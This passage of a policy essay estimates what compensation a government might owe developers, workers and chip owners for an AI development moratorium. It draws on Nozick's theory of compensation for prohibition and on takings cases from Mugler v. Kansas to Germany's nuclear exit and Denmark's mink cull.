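| People in small laboratories | $300 million | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $500 million | $1,161 billion | $1,950 billion |

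The last column assumes market compensation for developers and full compensation for everyone else. Employees could in theory demand a price for stopping too, which would raise the total. The table also leaves out orders that chip makers and builders had hoped for but not yet received, and the life-years patients would lose, which no dollar amount can adequately measure.

The zeros are the entries most open to dispute. They assume that companies can't be disadvantaged in Nozick's sense and that nearly all of their shareholders would stay above the normal situation, though a few would fall below it. If 10,000 small savers had put everything into AI shares and each ended up $20,000 below normal, they would add $200 million to the debt, provided that owning shares in a forbidden business is enough for a claim.

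### What moves the total

For a five-year ban, changing one assumption at a time gives these totals for full compensation, compared with $1,161 billion in the example:

| Assumption | Lower total | Higher total |
|---|---|---|
| New models account for 25% or 75% of developers' value, instead of 50% | $650 billion | $1,673 billion |
| Foreign rivals keep none or 50% of future profits, instead of 25% | $836 billion | $1,487 billion |
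| Late profits lose 5% or 15% a year, instead of 10% | $934 billion | $1,338 billion |
| All or none of the training capacity finds another use, instead of half | $1,041 billion | $1,281 billion |

The share of developers' value that depends on new models matters most to the size of the debt, and it is hard to estimate from outside. A company's share price does not separate the value of its current products from the value of those it may build. Developers would have a strong incentive to claim that nearly all of the value lay in future products. That claim would be harder to defend for a developer that had told regulators its present models were already enough to transform the economy.

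Developers might also keep improving their methods during a five-year ban and make up half the delay afterwards, which would reduce the total to about $928 billion. But a ban that allowed this would also give the public less time to make AI safe, so supporters of a moratorium can't count on a pause that is both cheap and long.

The choice of measure affects the debt far more than any of these. Full compensation for the five-year ban is more than 2,000 times the payment for disadvantage. Fully compensating all 30,000 people whose work the government stopped, including those with savings and good offers, would cost $18 billion, less than 2% of the full total. Nearly all the rest is profit that companies and their shareholders would have made. Whether a pause creates a debt in the hundreds of millions or in the trillions therefore depends mainly on whether Nozick was right to compensate people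 only for disadvantage and not for every loss.

A stricter ban would increase the smallest measure most, because it would reach poorer people. Suppose an international treaty prevented 200,000 programmers in poor countries from taking up AI work for five years, and that each was in the same position as the Kenyan programmer. If the Kenyan average counts as normal, the debt to them would be $700 a year each, or $700 million in total. If the world average does, it would be $4,500 a year each, or $4.5 billion. Using the world average instead of the Kenyan one would therefore add $3.8 billion to the debt, more than all the American claims for disadvantage combined.

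## Who would pay, and whether a pause must pay its way

Nozick makes the prohibitors pay for the disadvantage a ban causes, but Rabinowitz asked who the prohibitors are. They could be everyone who becomes safer, or only those who endorse the ban and agree to pay. The difference hardly matters when a dozen neighbours close a factory, but an AI moratorium that worked would protect nearly everyone on Earth, including people who had campaigned against it. Charging only its supporters would give its opponents the same safety for free, while charging everyone would make people who think AI is harmless help pay for protection from it.

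### When a ban pays its way

Nozick expected that the duty to compensate would prevent bad bans. On page 83, he considers a ban whose added security is worth less to the prohibitors than the disadvantage the ban would cause. They would be unable or unwilling to pay enough compensation, so they wouldn't impose the ban, which he thought was the proper result. If each of *n* people would pay *b* for the added security, and the total disadvantage is *D*, the ban pays its way when *n* × *b* is at least *D*.

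To apply this test to the worked example of an American moratorium, we divide the debt among 340 million Americans. Suppose each of them would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which values a life at $10 million. The last column shows how much the moratorium would have to reduce each person's risk of death to be worth its price.

| Ban and measure of compensation | Debt | Cost per American | Reduction in risk needed |
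|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, disadvantage only | $12 million | 4 cents | 1 in 280 million |
| Six months, full compensation | $96.5 billion | $284 | 1 in 35,000 |
| Five years, disadvantage only | $500 million | $1.47 | 1 in 6.8 million |
| Five years, full compensation | $1,161 billion | $3,415 | 1 in 2,900 |

If the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, a five-year ban would be worth full compensation if it removed about a tenth of the danger. If LeCun is right that the danger is below 0.01%, even removing all of it would be worth less than $1,000 per person, so the ban would fail the test at full compensation, though it could still easily pass at $1.47.

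Nozick's own measure therefore makes the test very easy to pass. Suppose a five-year ban reduced everyone's risk by one in 100,000. Americans would value that at $34 billion, far more than the $500 million they would owe for disadvantage, so the ban would pass even if it cost developers and others more than $1 trillion. Nozick said only that a ban which fails the test shouldn't happen, so a ban can pass without being worthwhile. This one wouldn't be worthwhile unless it also did a great deal of good abroad or for later generations.

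### People who can't pay for their own safety

The test can also block worthwhile bans, because it measures security by what the prohibitors can pay. Suppose a factory exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a one-in-1,000 risk of death, and closing it would leave its workers with a total disadvantage of $200,000. In a rich suburb, the neighbours might pay $10,000 each, or $10 million in total, and the factory would close. In a poor village, they might be able to pay only $100 each, or $100,000 in total, and the factory would stay open, even though the expected harm, one death, is the same in both places.

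In a note on pollution, Nozick suggested that people who favour a worthy activity that can't pay its way may donate to it. Donors could help the villagers in the same way, but the villagers' safety would then depend on other people's generosity.

Foreigners pose a similar problem, because more than 95% of the people an American moratorium might protect live in other countries, and Congress can't tax them. If a six-month ban reduced everyone's risk by one in 100,000, Americans would value it at $34 billion, well short of the $96.5 billion needed for full compensation. If the other 7.7 billion people were willing to pay an average of $20 each, their $154 billion would raise the ban's value above its cost. But no one could make them contribute, and each country could hope that the United States would pay anyway.

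Future generations can't contribute before they are born, though they may have the most to gain from avoiding extinction. A government could borrow the money and leave them to repay part of it. At 3% interest, repaying $1,161 billion over 30 years would cost about $59 billion a year. Nozick would probably have objected, because he denied that people owe their society a "general floating debt" for the language and institutions that earlier generations left them. By the same reasoning, they wouldn't owe anything for a ban imposed before they were born.

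### How much poor prohibitors must pay

Nozick returned to the problem of poverty in a chapter 6 footnote on preventive restraint. He asked whether a community of subsistence farmers could restrain a very dangerous person they were too poor to compensate. He answered that they could, as long as they gave up enough to leave themselves about as badly off as the person they restrained.

Suppose ten people are each at 52 on a scale where 50 is the normal situation. Nine of them restrain the tenth, who falls to 20, a disadvantage of 30. The nine can give up 2 each, or 18 in all, before they fall below the normal situation. Nozick requires them to keep compensating the tenth until all ten are at 48.8. Each of the nine then gives up 3.2 in total, and all ten end up with the same disadvantage of 1.2.

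Nozick wasn't sure how to define an equivalent position. It could mean that everyone ends up at the same level, loses the same amount or loses the same percentage. In this example all three definitions lead to the same result, because everyone started at 52.

The footnote seems to conflict with page 83, where people who can't afford to compensate others don't impose the ban. The two passages are consistent if page 83 is only about bans that do more harm than good, and the footnote is about people who would gain a great deal from a ban but have little money. But then people can't tell whether a ban is justified just from whether its supporters can raise the money. They have to compare the farmers' safety with the prisoner's loss directly.

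Another problem, which Rabinowitz noted, is that someone already extremely disadvantaged may forbid any sufficiently risky act without paying, since paying would put them further below the person they stopped. In a state of nature, where anyone may enforce the rules alone, one of the poorest people on Earth could forbid a dangerous training run for free. Rich countries might then ask a poor one to announce a moratorium on their behalf. The obvious reply is that whoever enforces the ban for their own safety is also a prohibitor, so the rich countries would still owe compensation. The United States, in any case, can easily afford $500 million. The exemption would matter more to a poor country that restricted its own programmers.

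### Why each person may refuse to contribute

Rabinowitz also asked how the prohibitors could raise the money without violating anyone's rights. Suppose they owe *m* dollars and the ban would protect *n* people. Everyone might prefer paying *m*/*n* and having the ban to paying nothing and living with the danger, but each person would rather the others paid. If enough people hold out for that, the ban fails.

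For the five-year moratorium, an equal share of full compensation would be about $8,900 for each of 130 million households. If 70% of them refused to pay, each of the rest would owe nearly $30,000. That is more than the $20,000 maximum that the worked example assumed households would pay, so the ban would collapse. If developers were compensated only for disadvantage, the same refusals would raise each share from about $4 to $13, which the remaining households could easily afford. A rich donor could also pay the whole $500 million. Rabinowitz's objection is therefore much more serious for anyone who wants to give developers full compensation than for Nozick.

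A government would normally deal with hold-outs by taxing them. Nozick has trouble allowing this because he rejected the principle that people who benefit from others' cooperation must do their share. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed this principle, and John Rawls named it the principle of fairness. Nozick imagined that the 364 other adults in your neighbourhood set up a loudspeaker system and assign each person a day to play records and tell stories. You sometimes open your window and enjoy it. Your turn comes after 138 days, but Nozick thought you had no obligation to take it. He compared enforcing such obligations to throwing a book into someone's house and then taking money for it.

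Rabinowitz thought that being saved from harm was different from being given a book. If you find someone unconscious in the street and call an ambulance, it seems reasonable to ask them to pay for it later. The same is true if you board up a neighbour's broken windows after a storm while they are on holiday and can't be reached. He therefore suggested a narrower principle of fairness. A rule could bind people who had never agreed to it, and be enforced against them, if it protected their rights and left them better off overall. He added that getting everyone's agreement may be very expensive, and that it may be impossible to protect some people without protecting everyone.

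This suits a moratorium quite well, but unlike the patient in the street, who can't refuse the ambulance, many taxpayers would refuse to pay for an AI ban. Some would think there was no danger. The woman with ALS might believe in the danger and still be worse off because the ban delayed her cure. Rabinowitz's principle would excuse her from paying, but a tax collector couldn't easily tell her apart from someone who merely wanted to save money. Rabinowitz also accepted that his principle was inconsistent with Nozick's rule against crossing boundaries without consent. He thought people would need democratic procedures to decide who could make and enforce such rules, which amounts to abandoning Nozick's approach.

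### Protection for subscribers only

Nozick proposes a way to fund the independents' protection without forcing anyone to pay. On page 114, he imagines that agencies sell two kinds of policy. Both cover theft and assault, but only one also protects the client from independents who use risky methods to punish people. Only clients who buy this fuller policy forbid the independents to do anything, so only those clients owe the independents compensation. Nozick expects almost everyone to buy it, despite the extra cost.

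As Rabinowitz notes, this works because an agency can protect one client without protecting another. It can stop an independent from punishing Ann, who has the fuller policy, and let him try to punish Bob, who doesn't. Ann has a good reason to pay because she would lose her protection if she stopped.

No agency could sell protection from human extinction in this way. If it stopped a training run to protect Ann, it would protect Bob too. Either of them could buy the cheaper policy and be just as safe, as long as the other bought the more expensive one, so Nozick has no reason to expect that almost everyone would buy the more expensive one. Protection from some other AI dangers can be sold to individual buyers. A bank, for example, can pay for better defences against AI-assisted hackers without protecting its competitors. But people want a moratorium mainly because of the dangers that nobody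 could avoid alone.

An agency could bundle the AI ban with protection from burglars, so that anyone who wanted the protection had to pay for both. A competitor would then offer protection from burglars alone at a slightly lower price. If the agency had no competitors, its fee would be very hard to distinguish from a tax.

People could instead sign a pledge that bound them only once enough others had signed. This would reassure people afraid of wasting their money, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who expected the pledge to succeed without them. Nozick himself wrote that it is in each individual's interest to stay out of an otherwise unanimous agreement (p. 90), and he relied on people generally doing what morality requires.

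### How much safety a pause would buy

The pay-its-way test also assumes that prohibitors know how much safer a ban would make them. Using a model of a single laboratory, Gan estimates that a delay for safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. The catastrophe is a loss of control during the 18 months that an unregulated laboratory takes to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than from measurements.

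In Gan's main plan, the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the laboratory can use the rest to continue the safety research. Customers lose only 13% of services over five years, but they get nothing for the first 30 months, and a company with no other income might not survive that long. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, a plan with seven and a half months of safety research at the start also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose only 4.1% of services.

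Gan doesn't convert the reduced risk into money, but we can do so roughly. Suppose the risk at full speed were 5% instead of 75%, and the main plan reduced it by the same proportion, to about 0.3%. At $10 million per life, that reduction would be worth $470,000 to each person. Few people could pay that much, but even a hundredth of it would cover each American's share of full compensation for the five-year ban.

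The result depends heavily on safety research being productive. Gan's central estimate is that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger, but nobody has measured the true figure. If the research achieved nothing, a rule that slowed development by limiting computing power would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer running each dangerous model. The prohibitors would then owe compensation for a rule that had made them less safe.

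Gan also treats foreign competition simply as a one-year deadline. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the American lead over China at about six months, close to Amodei's estimate. It also predicts that an agreement between the two countries would hold for only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. Americans could therefore pay for a five-year ban and get much less than five years of safety.

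### When two rivals would both pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this competition as a game in which two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets less, or nothing if the winner takes everything. A winner that has raced has a 15% chance of losing control, in which case both states suffer a loss of *C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, while pausing eliminates the danger from its own AI.

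The model's formulas give these results for two equally capable states:

| Conditions | Both race | Each pauses only if the other does | Both pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, ability usually decides | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, luck matters more | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30%, ability usually decides | *C* below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

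In the first row, each state would pause regardless of what the other did only if losing control were about nine times as bad as winning was good. Anyone who thinks losing control means extinction may readily accept that ratio. In the middle column, each state would willingly pause if it trusted the other to do the same, so neither needs payment, but both need a reliable way to check that the other has paused.

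A race between unequal states is harder to stop. Suppose the winner takes everything, ability usually decides who wins, and the leading state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races. The leader might then have to offer its rival something to stop. That deal would be between governments, and any money might never reach a programmer who lost their job because of the pause.

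The conclusion that a pause can serve a state's own interest is plausible, but the model may make pausing look better than it is. In the model, a state that pauses can still win and faces no risk from its own AI. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work with the Future of Life Institute, acknowledge that they treat each country as a single actor, so the model can't show whether a country's taxpayers would agree to compensate its developers.

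### What developers would owe for going ahead

Soares proposes instead that AI developers pay everyone they endanger in advance, a scheme he calls apocalypse insurance. He argues that people who take large risks with others' lives, and keep the profits if all goes well, are in effect stealing from them. Ordinary liability insurance can't solve this, because it pays after the damage, and nobody would be left to collect after human extinction.

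The idea resembles one of the schemes Nozick considered, in which someone may do a risky act if they compensate everyone exposed to the risk. Rabinowitz thought it would be fairer to pay people once for the exposure and again if they were harmed, much as workers in dangerous jobs expect both higher wages and compensation for injuries. If the harm is extinction, the second payment is impossible, so the first has to cover everything.

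At $10 million per life, a training run with a one-in-950 risk of killing everyone would cost about $10,500 per person, or $84 trillion for eight billion people. No developer could pay that, so the scheme would amount to a ban. At LeCun's level of risk, less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per run, the total would be below $80 billion. Soares would charge more, because he would also count the future humanity stood to lose.

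Soares would let developers borrow against their future success, which creates a loophole. A developer could promise everyone a share of its profits instead of cash. If its AI killed everyone, it would never have to keep the promise. People might still accept the offer if the share was large enough, but the promise would do little to make a reckless company more careful.

Soares doesn't expect governments to adopt apocalypse insurance, and he supports a shutdown enforced by states as a last resort. A developer can't both owe the public for the danger of a training run and be owed compensation for a ban on that same run. It may owe the people it endangers if it goes ahead, but if the government stops the run, the run has endangered no one and the government may owe the developer compensation. So a supporter of both ideas can't cite what the developer would have owed for that run as a reason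 not to compensate it for the ban.

Earlier training runs, however, could reduce what a company is owed for a moratorium. Suppose its past models exposed everyone to a one-in-100,000 risk, and it should have paid each person $100. It would owe Americans $34 billion. If full compensation for the moratorium would otherwise be $40 billion, the government might reasonably deduct the $34 billion and pay the company the remaining $6 billion. But it would be hard to justify making the same deduction from what the government owed an engineer who had lost a job and fallen below the normal situation. The company took the risks and kept most of the profits, and few employees had any say in whether to take those risks.

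### Payment in the pause proposals

Supporters of a pause have said more about its costs than about who should get compensation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts that its treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. It suggests persuading countries to join by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using economic sanctions if that isn't enough. In the Sanders–Casar bill, none of the main provisions that Stan and Roll Call reported would pay anyone.

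MIRI based the draft treaty's statement of purpose on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which tries to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, the speaker describes access to nuclear power as "sort of compensation" for countries that gave up the chance to have the weapons. An AI treaty could make a similar bargain, but Nozick's principle requires compensating individuals. If Kenya got access to a foreign data centre, a Kenyan programmer whose work the treaty had banned would benefit only if the access helped to replace that work.

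Chip owners would get something closer to compensation in kind. The notes in *Article V Chip Consolidation*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explain how a draft treaty would bring clusters of more than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Governments wouldn't have to take ownership of the chips. Large data centres could stay where they were and run older models under supervision. Smaller owners might have to let the authorities move their chips to a larger centre, but could still use them remotely. According to the notes, this wouldn't be very burdensome, since many companies already rent computers they never see.

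They are probably right about most owners. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, and a small laboratory that could still use them remotely would lose only a little convenience, as long as its work remained legal. The notes mention no payment for the move, but the government could cover it cheaply. An owner would need far more if the chips had to be switched off because they weren't safe to use. The notes also say that chips might have to be destroyed if a country kept violating the treaty. A laboratory that had obeyed every rule could then lose its equipment because its government had cheated.

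## What governments have paid when they banned risky businesses

A company stopped by a moratorium could sue for the compensation that the pause proposals leave out. In the United States it would rely on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The clause plainly applies when the army takes a farm for a firing range. American courts have been much less willing to apply it when a government lets owners keep their property but forbids a dangerous use of it.

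### The brewer who got nothing

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, three years before the state's voters banned making beer. The building was worth $10,000 as a brewery and at most $2,500 for anything else. Mugler kept brewing, and the state convicted him. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a government that bans a use of property as harmful to health, morals or safety does not take the property for public benefit. Mugler still owned the building and could use it for any lawful purpose, so Kansas owed him nothing.

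In *State v. Walruff* (1886), a federal court in Kansas had considered another brewery, worth $50,000 for making beer and no more than $5,000 for any other use. According to Oxford University Press's *State of Kansas v. Walruff*, Judge David Brewer declared that a state could not prohibit a legal business without paying compensation. The Supreme Court rejected that view in *Mugler*, reasoning that a duty to pay would cripple a government's power to protect the public. Nozick held nearly the opposite view, that the duty to pay is part of what makes the ban permissible.

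Owners lost later cases too. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in a residential area, though one brickyard owner said it cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. The government doesn't even have to show that the business is dangerous. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, to free miners and equipment for more useful work. The order lasted until 1945. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Court refused them compensation.

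### When a loss becomes a taking

The Court had accepted in 1922 that a regulation can go so far that it amounts to a taking. *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) supplied the usual test. New York had made Grand Central Terminal a landmark and refused to let its owner build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top, for which a developer had promised at least $3 million a year. The Court weighed three things:

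- how much the rule cost the owner
- how far it upset expectations on which the owner had based investments
- the character of the government's action, since a physical invasion is more like a taking than a rule that adjusts the benefits and burdens of economic life

The owner lost because it could still use the terminal as it had for 65 years and could transfer some of the unused building rights to nearby sites. This is much like Nozick's point about the manufacturer who loses only his best option.

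The main exception comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). In 1986 David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, where he planned to build houses. Two years later South Carolina passed a law that barred him from building there. A trial court found that the lots had become worthless. The Supreme Court held that a government must compensate the owner when a rule removes all economically beneficial use of land, whatever the rule's purpose, unless property or nuisance law already forbade that use. South Carolina couldn't point to any such law and settled for about $1.6 million, roughly half of it for the lots and the rest for interest and legal costs.

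The nuisance exception can cover uses that were legal when they began. The Court's example was a nuclear plant whose owner discovers that it stands on an earthquake fault. The government may order the owner to remove the plant without paying compensation, because new knowledge can show that a use was dangerous all along. The Court also warned owners of personal property, as opposed to land, that new regulation might make their property worthless.

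*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) is the closest of these cases to a pause. To protect Lake Tahoe from pollution, a planning agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land for 32 months while it wrote permanent rules. The landowners argued that they were automatically owed compensation under *Lucas* because they had lost every use of their land during that time. The Court rejected this argument because the land would recover its value when the moratorium ended, and the landowners received nothing. It held that courts must apply the *Penn Central* test to temporary bans, though the majority thought that a ban lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

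The outcome often depends on which test the court applies. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, repeats the common observation that owners tend to win under fixed rules like the one in *Lucas*, while governments do much better under *Penn Central*.

### Bump stocks

In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 58 people with rifles fitted with bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. The federal government then reclassified bump stocks as machine guns, which had been illegal to sell or own since 1986, except for those already lawfully owned. Owners had 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in.

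Two owners sued for the value of their bump stocks. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the owners accepted that the new rule was a valid reading of the 1986 law. On that reading, the court reasoned, they had never had a right to keep the devices, so the government had taken nothing from them. The court did not rely on the devices' danger, and it expressly left open when a safety ban on possession requires payment. According to the Fed Circuit Blog (2021), Judge Evan Wallach would have decided a companion case on the government's power to protect public safety, the ground used in *Mugler*.

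In 2024 the Supreme Court held that bump stocks are not machine guns and struck down the rule, which removed the basis of *McCutchen*. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims let the devices' inventor and his company, Slide Fire, sue over more than 85,000 bump stocks that they destroyed. They value the devices at $350 to $1,200 each, or $30 million to $102 million in total. The court also let them claim for ten patents and for the cost of destroying the devices. It ruled that they cannot recover lost revenue, and it has not awarded any money yet. A federal court in Texas has let another owner's claim proceed in *Lane v. United States*.

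The same court noted that Congress had let people keep their existing machine guns in 1986 partly to avoid paying a lot of compensation. A moratorium that let developers keep their current models would also reduce the compensation a government had to pay.

### Germany's reactors

Germany's nuclear exit is the best-known case of a government closing a legal, high-risk industry and then compensating its owners. In 2001 the government and the power companies agreed on how much more electricity each reactor could produce, and a 2002 law adopted those limits (Federal Constitutional Court, 2020). In late 2010 a new government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Within months of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany reversed the extension and gave every reactor a fixed closing date.

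Three companies challenged Germany's nuclear exit in the Federal Constitutional Court. The *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* upheld most of it. The state could close the reactors and withdraw the extra years of operation without paying compensation for them. The volumes of electricity the reactors were allowed to produce were not property in their own right, and closing the reactors was not expropriation because the state didn't acquire them.

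The court found fault on two narrower points. First, Vattenfall and RWE could no longer use substantial parts of their 2002 volumes within their own groups, according to the headnotes of the German text, *Urteil BVG zum Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren* (2016). These volumes deserved special protection because they came from a compromise to which the companies had contributed, whereas the 2010 extension was a political decision that a later parliament could undo. Second, Clean Energy Wire (2016) reported, companies received no compensation for investments they had made in "good faith". They had spent this money on their reactors in late 2010 and early 2011 because the government had just extended the reactors' lives.

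Parliament passed an amendment in 2018, but it never took effect. In 2020, in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, the court ruled that lawmakers still had to remedy the violations. The government settled in March 2021 for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall got €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. More than nine-tenths of the total was for electricity that Vattenfall and RWE could no longer generate, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, and the rest was for wasted investment. In return, the companies dropped their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's claim for more than €4 billion before an international tribunal.

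Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, so the court let it rely on the German right to property only as an exception, out of openness to European law. It would be an odd claimant under Nozick's principle, since its owner is a government and nobody in Sweden fell below the normal situation because two German reactors closed.

### Denmark's mink

On 4 November 2020 the Danish government ordered farmers to kill every mink in the country, about 15 million animals. A mutated form of the coronavirus had spread from mink to people, and officials feared that vaccines would work less well against it. The government then had legal authority to kill herds only on or near infected farms. In December Parliament authorized the wider cull and banned mink farming. The ban eventually lasted two years.

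In January 2021 Denmark's government and several other political parties agreed on compensation of up to 18.8 billion kroner, about $3 billion, for mink farmers and businesses that depended heavily on them, such as makers of mink feed. Denmark's constitution requires full compensation for expropriated property, and the scheme followed that standard. It covered the dead mink, the remaining value of farm buildings and equipment, and lost earnings up to 2030. Nearly all the farmers chose to close for good. Pelt prices had been low for years, so any estimate of a decade of earnings was open to dispute.

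Denmark paid much more readily than Kansas partly because it had acted unlawfully and partly because it had millions of healthy animals killed, which is more like destroying property than restricting its use. Governments also have a practical reason to pay for animals they cull, since a farmer who expects no compensation may hide a sick herd. Likewise, an owner who expects no compensation for a moratorium could hide an unregistered cluster of chips.

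### Which losses states pay for

| Ban | What the claimants got | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|
| Brewing in Kansas | Nothing | None |
| Tower above Grand Central | Transferable building rights | Part of the lost development |
| Houses on Lucas's lots | About $1.6 million | Land, interest and legal costs |
| Building near Lake Tahoe | Nothing | None |
| Bump stocks | Nothing so far | Claims continue for devices, patents and the cost of destruction |
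| German reactors | €2.43 billion | Promised output and wasted investment |
| Danish mink farms | Up to 18.8 billion kroner | Animals, equipment and future earnings |

None of these governments paid for disadvantage in Nozick's sense. No court asked whether Lucas was rich or whether Mugler could find other work. The outcome usually depended on what had happened to a piece of property, but property loss and poverty don't always go together.

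When American courts do award compensation, they normally award the property's market value. This can be less than full compensation. An owner who wouldn't sell a house for less than $500,000 gets $400,000 if that is its market price. Lost profits are usually excluded. The Court of Federal Claims cited a case in which the army took a family's land for a weapons testing ground. The government had to pay for the land, but not for the corn-canning business that the loss of the land destroyed. But the price of a patent or a plot of land already reflects the profits that buyers expect from it, so the exclusion is less strict than it looks.

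Germany came closest to compensating for spending made in reliance on government policy, but most of its payments were for electricity that was never generated. Those payments resemble compensation for lost profit, limited to an amount the state had promised in 2002. Denmark went furthest towards full compensation, and its payments covered profits that no one had promised.

Germany's coal exit, which began in 2020, included the nearest thing to a payment for disadvantage, because it offered money to people who had lost a living rather than an asset. Older miners and power-station workers who lost their jobs could get a government allowance for up to five years, until they could draw a pension.

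Legal practice doesn't settle what is owed morally. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million for slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The payment was lawful, but it went to the wrong people. Some governments pay to end a lawsuit or win a vote, and others don't pay because no court will make them. Mugler's defeat therefore doesn't refute Nozick, nor does the Danish settlement prove that he asked for too little.

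### How a court would probably treat an AI moratorium

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and the public version did not return worldwide until 1 July. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that Congress has passed no law on stopping AI systems, so the government relied on export controls. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A moratorium passed by Congress would avoid that problem, leaving owners to argue only about compensation and constitutional rights.

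Little legal writing directly addresses compensation for a moratorium. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine laws that would require government approval for new models. They accept that money already spent on a restricted model may still warrant compensation, but they do not analyse the question. They also advise regulators to specify what entitlement a laboratory has to develop a model and when that entitlement begins. For example, a statute could state that a licence to train a model carries no right to renewal.

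Musser's *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) considers laws that force developers to publish information about their models. Model weights can be trade secrets, which the Supreme Court has treated as property since 1984. Musser thinks the clause may not protect patents, but the Court of Federal Claims had ruled a week earlier that it does, so that question is unsettled. A moratorium, however, wouldn't make anyone publish their weights, and a model that nobody has trained yet is not property.

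Developers would have the strongest claim if they could show a total loss, as Lucas did. Most could not, because they would keep their existing models and chips. TikTok made a similar claim when Congress required its Chinese parent company to sell it or face a ban, as *TakeTok* describes. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2024, partly because the company could still sell.

A developer could argue that its property is a single model rather than the whole company. Suppose a laboratory worth $100 billion has spent $2 billion on a half-trained model that a ban makes useless. That is only 2% of the company's value, but it is everything the laboratory spent on the model. Courts usually consider an owner's property as a whole, and in *Tahoe-Sierra* the Supreme Court refused to treat the 32 months of a building moratorium as a separate piece of property. But land near a lake keeps its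 value while the owner waits, whereas a half-trained model may be obsolete after five years. A laboratory that could finish nothing else would have a serious argument for treating the model separately.

Most claims would therefore go to the *Penn Central* test. In the worked example of an American moratorium, developers lost about 2% of the value of their frontier businesses to a six-month ban and about 26% to a five-year one. Mugler lost 75% of his brewery's value and the brickmaker lost more than 90% of his land's value, and neither received compensation. Developers' warnings to their own investors would weaken any claim that they expected to keep training without limits. The last part of the test would also favour the government, because a moratorium would apply to a whole industry and aim to prevent deaths. A court would probably reject most claims over a short pause.

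A longer ban carries more legal risk. The Sanders–Casar pause has no fixed end, and a halt lasting decades would be hard to present as time to write rules. The Court of Federal Claims treated the bump-stock rule as permanent because the government had meant it to last, even though courts later struck it down. The government also couldn't repeat the argument that won *McCutchen*, because no law that predates today's models forbade training them. It would have to rely on the nuisance exception and persuade a judge that large training runs are like the reactor on the fault line, although experts disagree about the danger far more than geologists disagree about where a fault lies.

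Orders to destroy AI systems or chips, which could result from the Sanders–Casar bill or MIRI's draft treaty, would be the most expensive. The bump-stock ruling supports compensation claims by owners who have to destroy their property. Musser notes that governments may sometimes take property without paying in an emergency. That exception would surely cover a system about to escape control, but probably not a warehouse of idle chips. If the government took over AI companies instead of restricting them, it would have an even weaker case for not paying. A writer for The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argues that Sanders's separate proposal to expropriate part of the industry would violate the Takings Clause.

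Disputes over data centres show the kinds of claims an AI pause could face. Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year moratorium on building them in May 2026. A developer with rights to buy 800 acres there claimed a taking, among other things, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). It asked for $100 million. The county soon repealed the moratorium, and the developer dropped the case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, as WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* reports. The county's position was weak mainly because Texas counties may lack the power to impose such a ban, a problem Congress would not have. In North Carolina, another company is suing because it spent more than $11 million after a county permit confirmed that it could build. That is closer to the German case, and a laboratory with a government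 charter to train a particular model could make the same argument.

Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* advises local governments to keep a moratorium short, exempt applications already under way and make exceptions for hardship. Congress could likewise exempt training runs that had already started, though exempting a very dangerous run would defeat the purpose of the pause. For disclosure laws, Musser suggests having an arbitrator value each claim, so that a court has less reason to strike down the whole law. Foreign investors might also be able to bring claims under investment treaties, which K&L Gates notes sometimes protect them better than American law does. Vattenfall used such a treaty against Germany.

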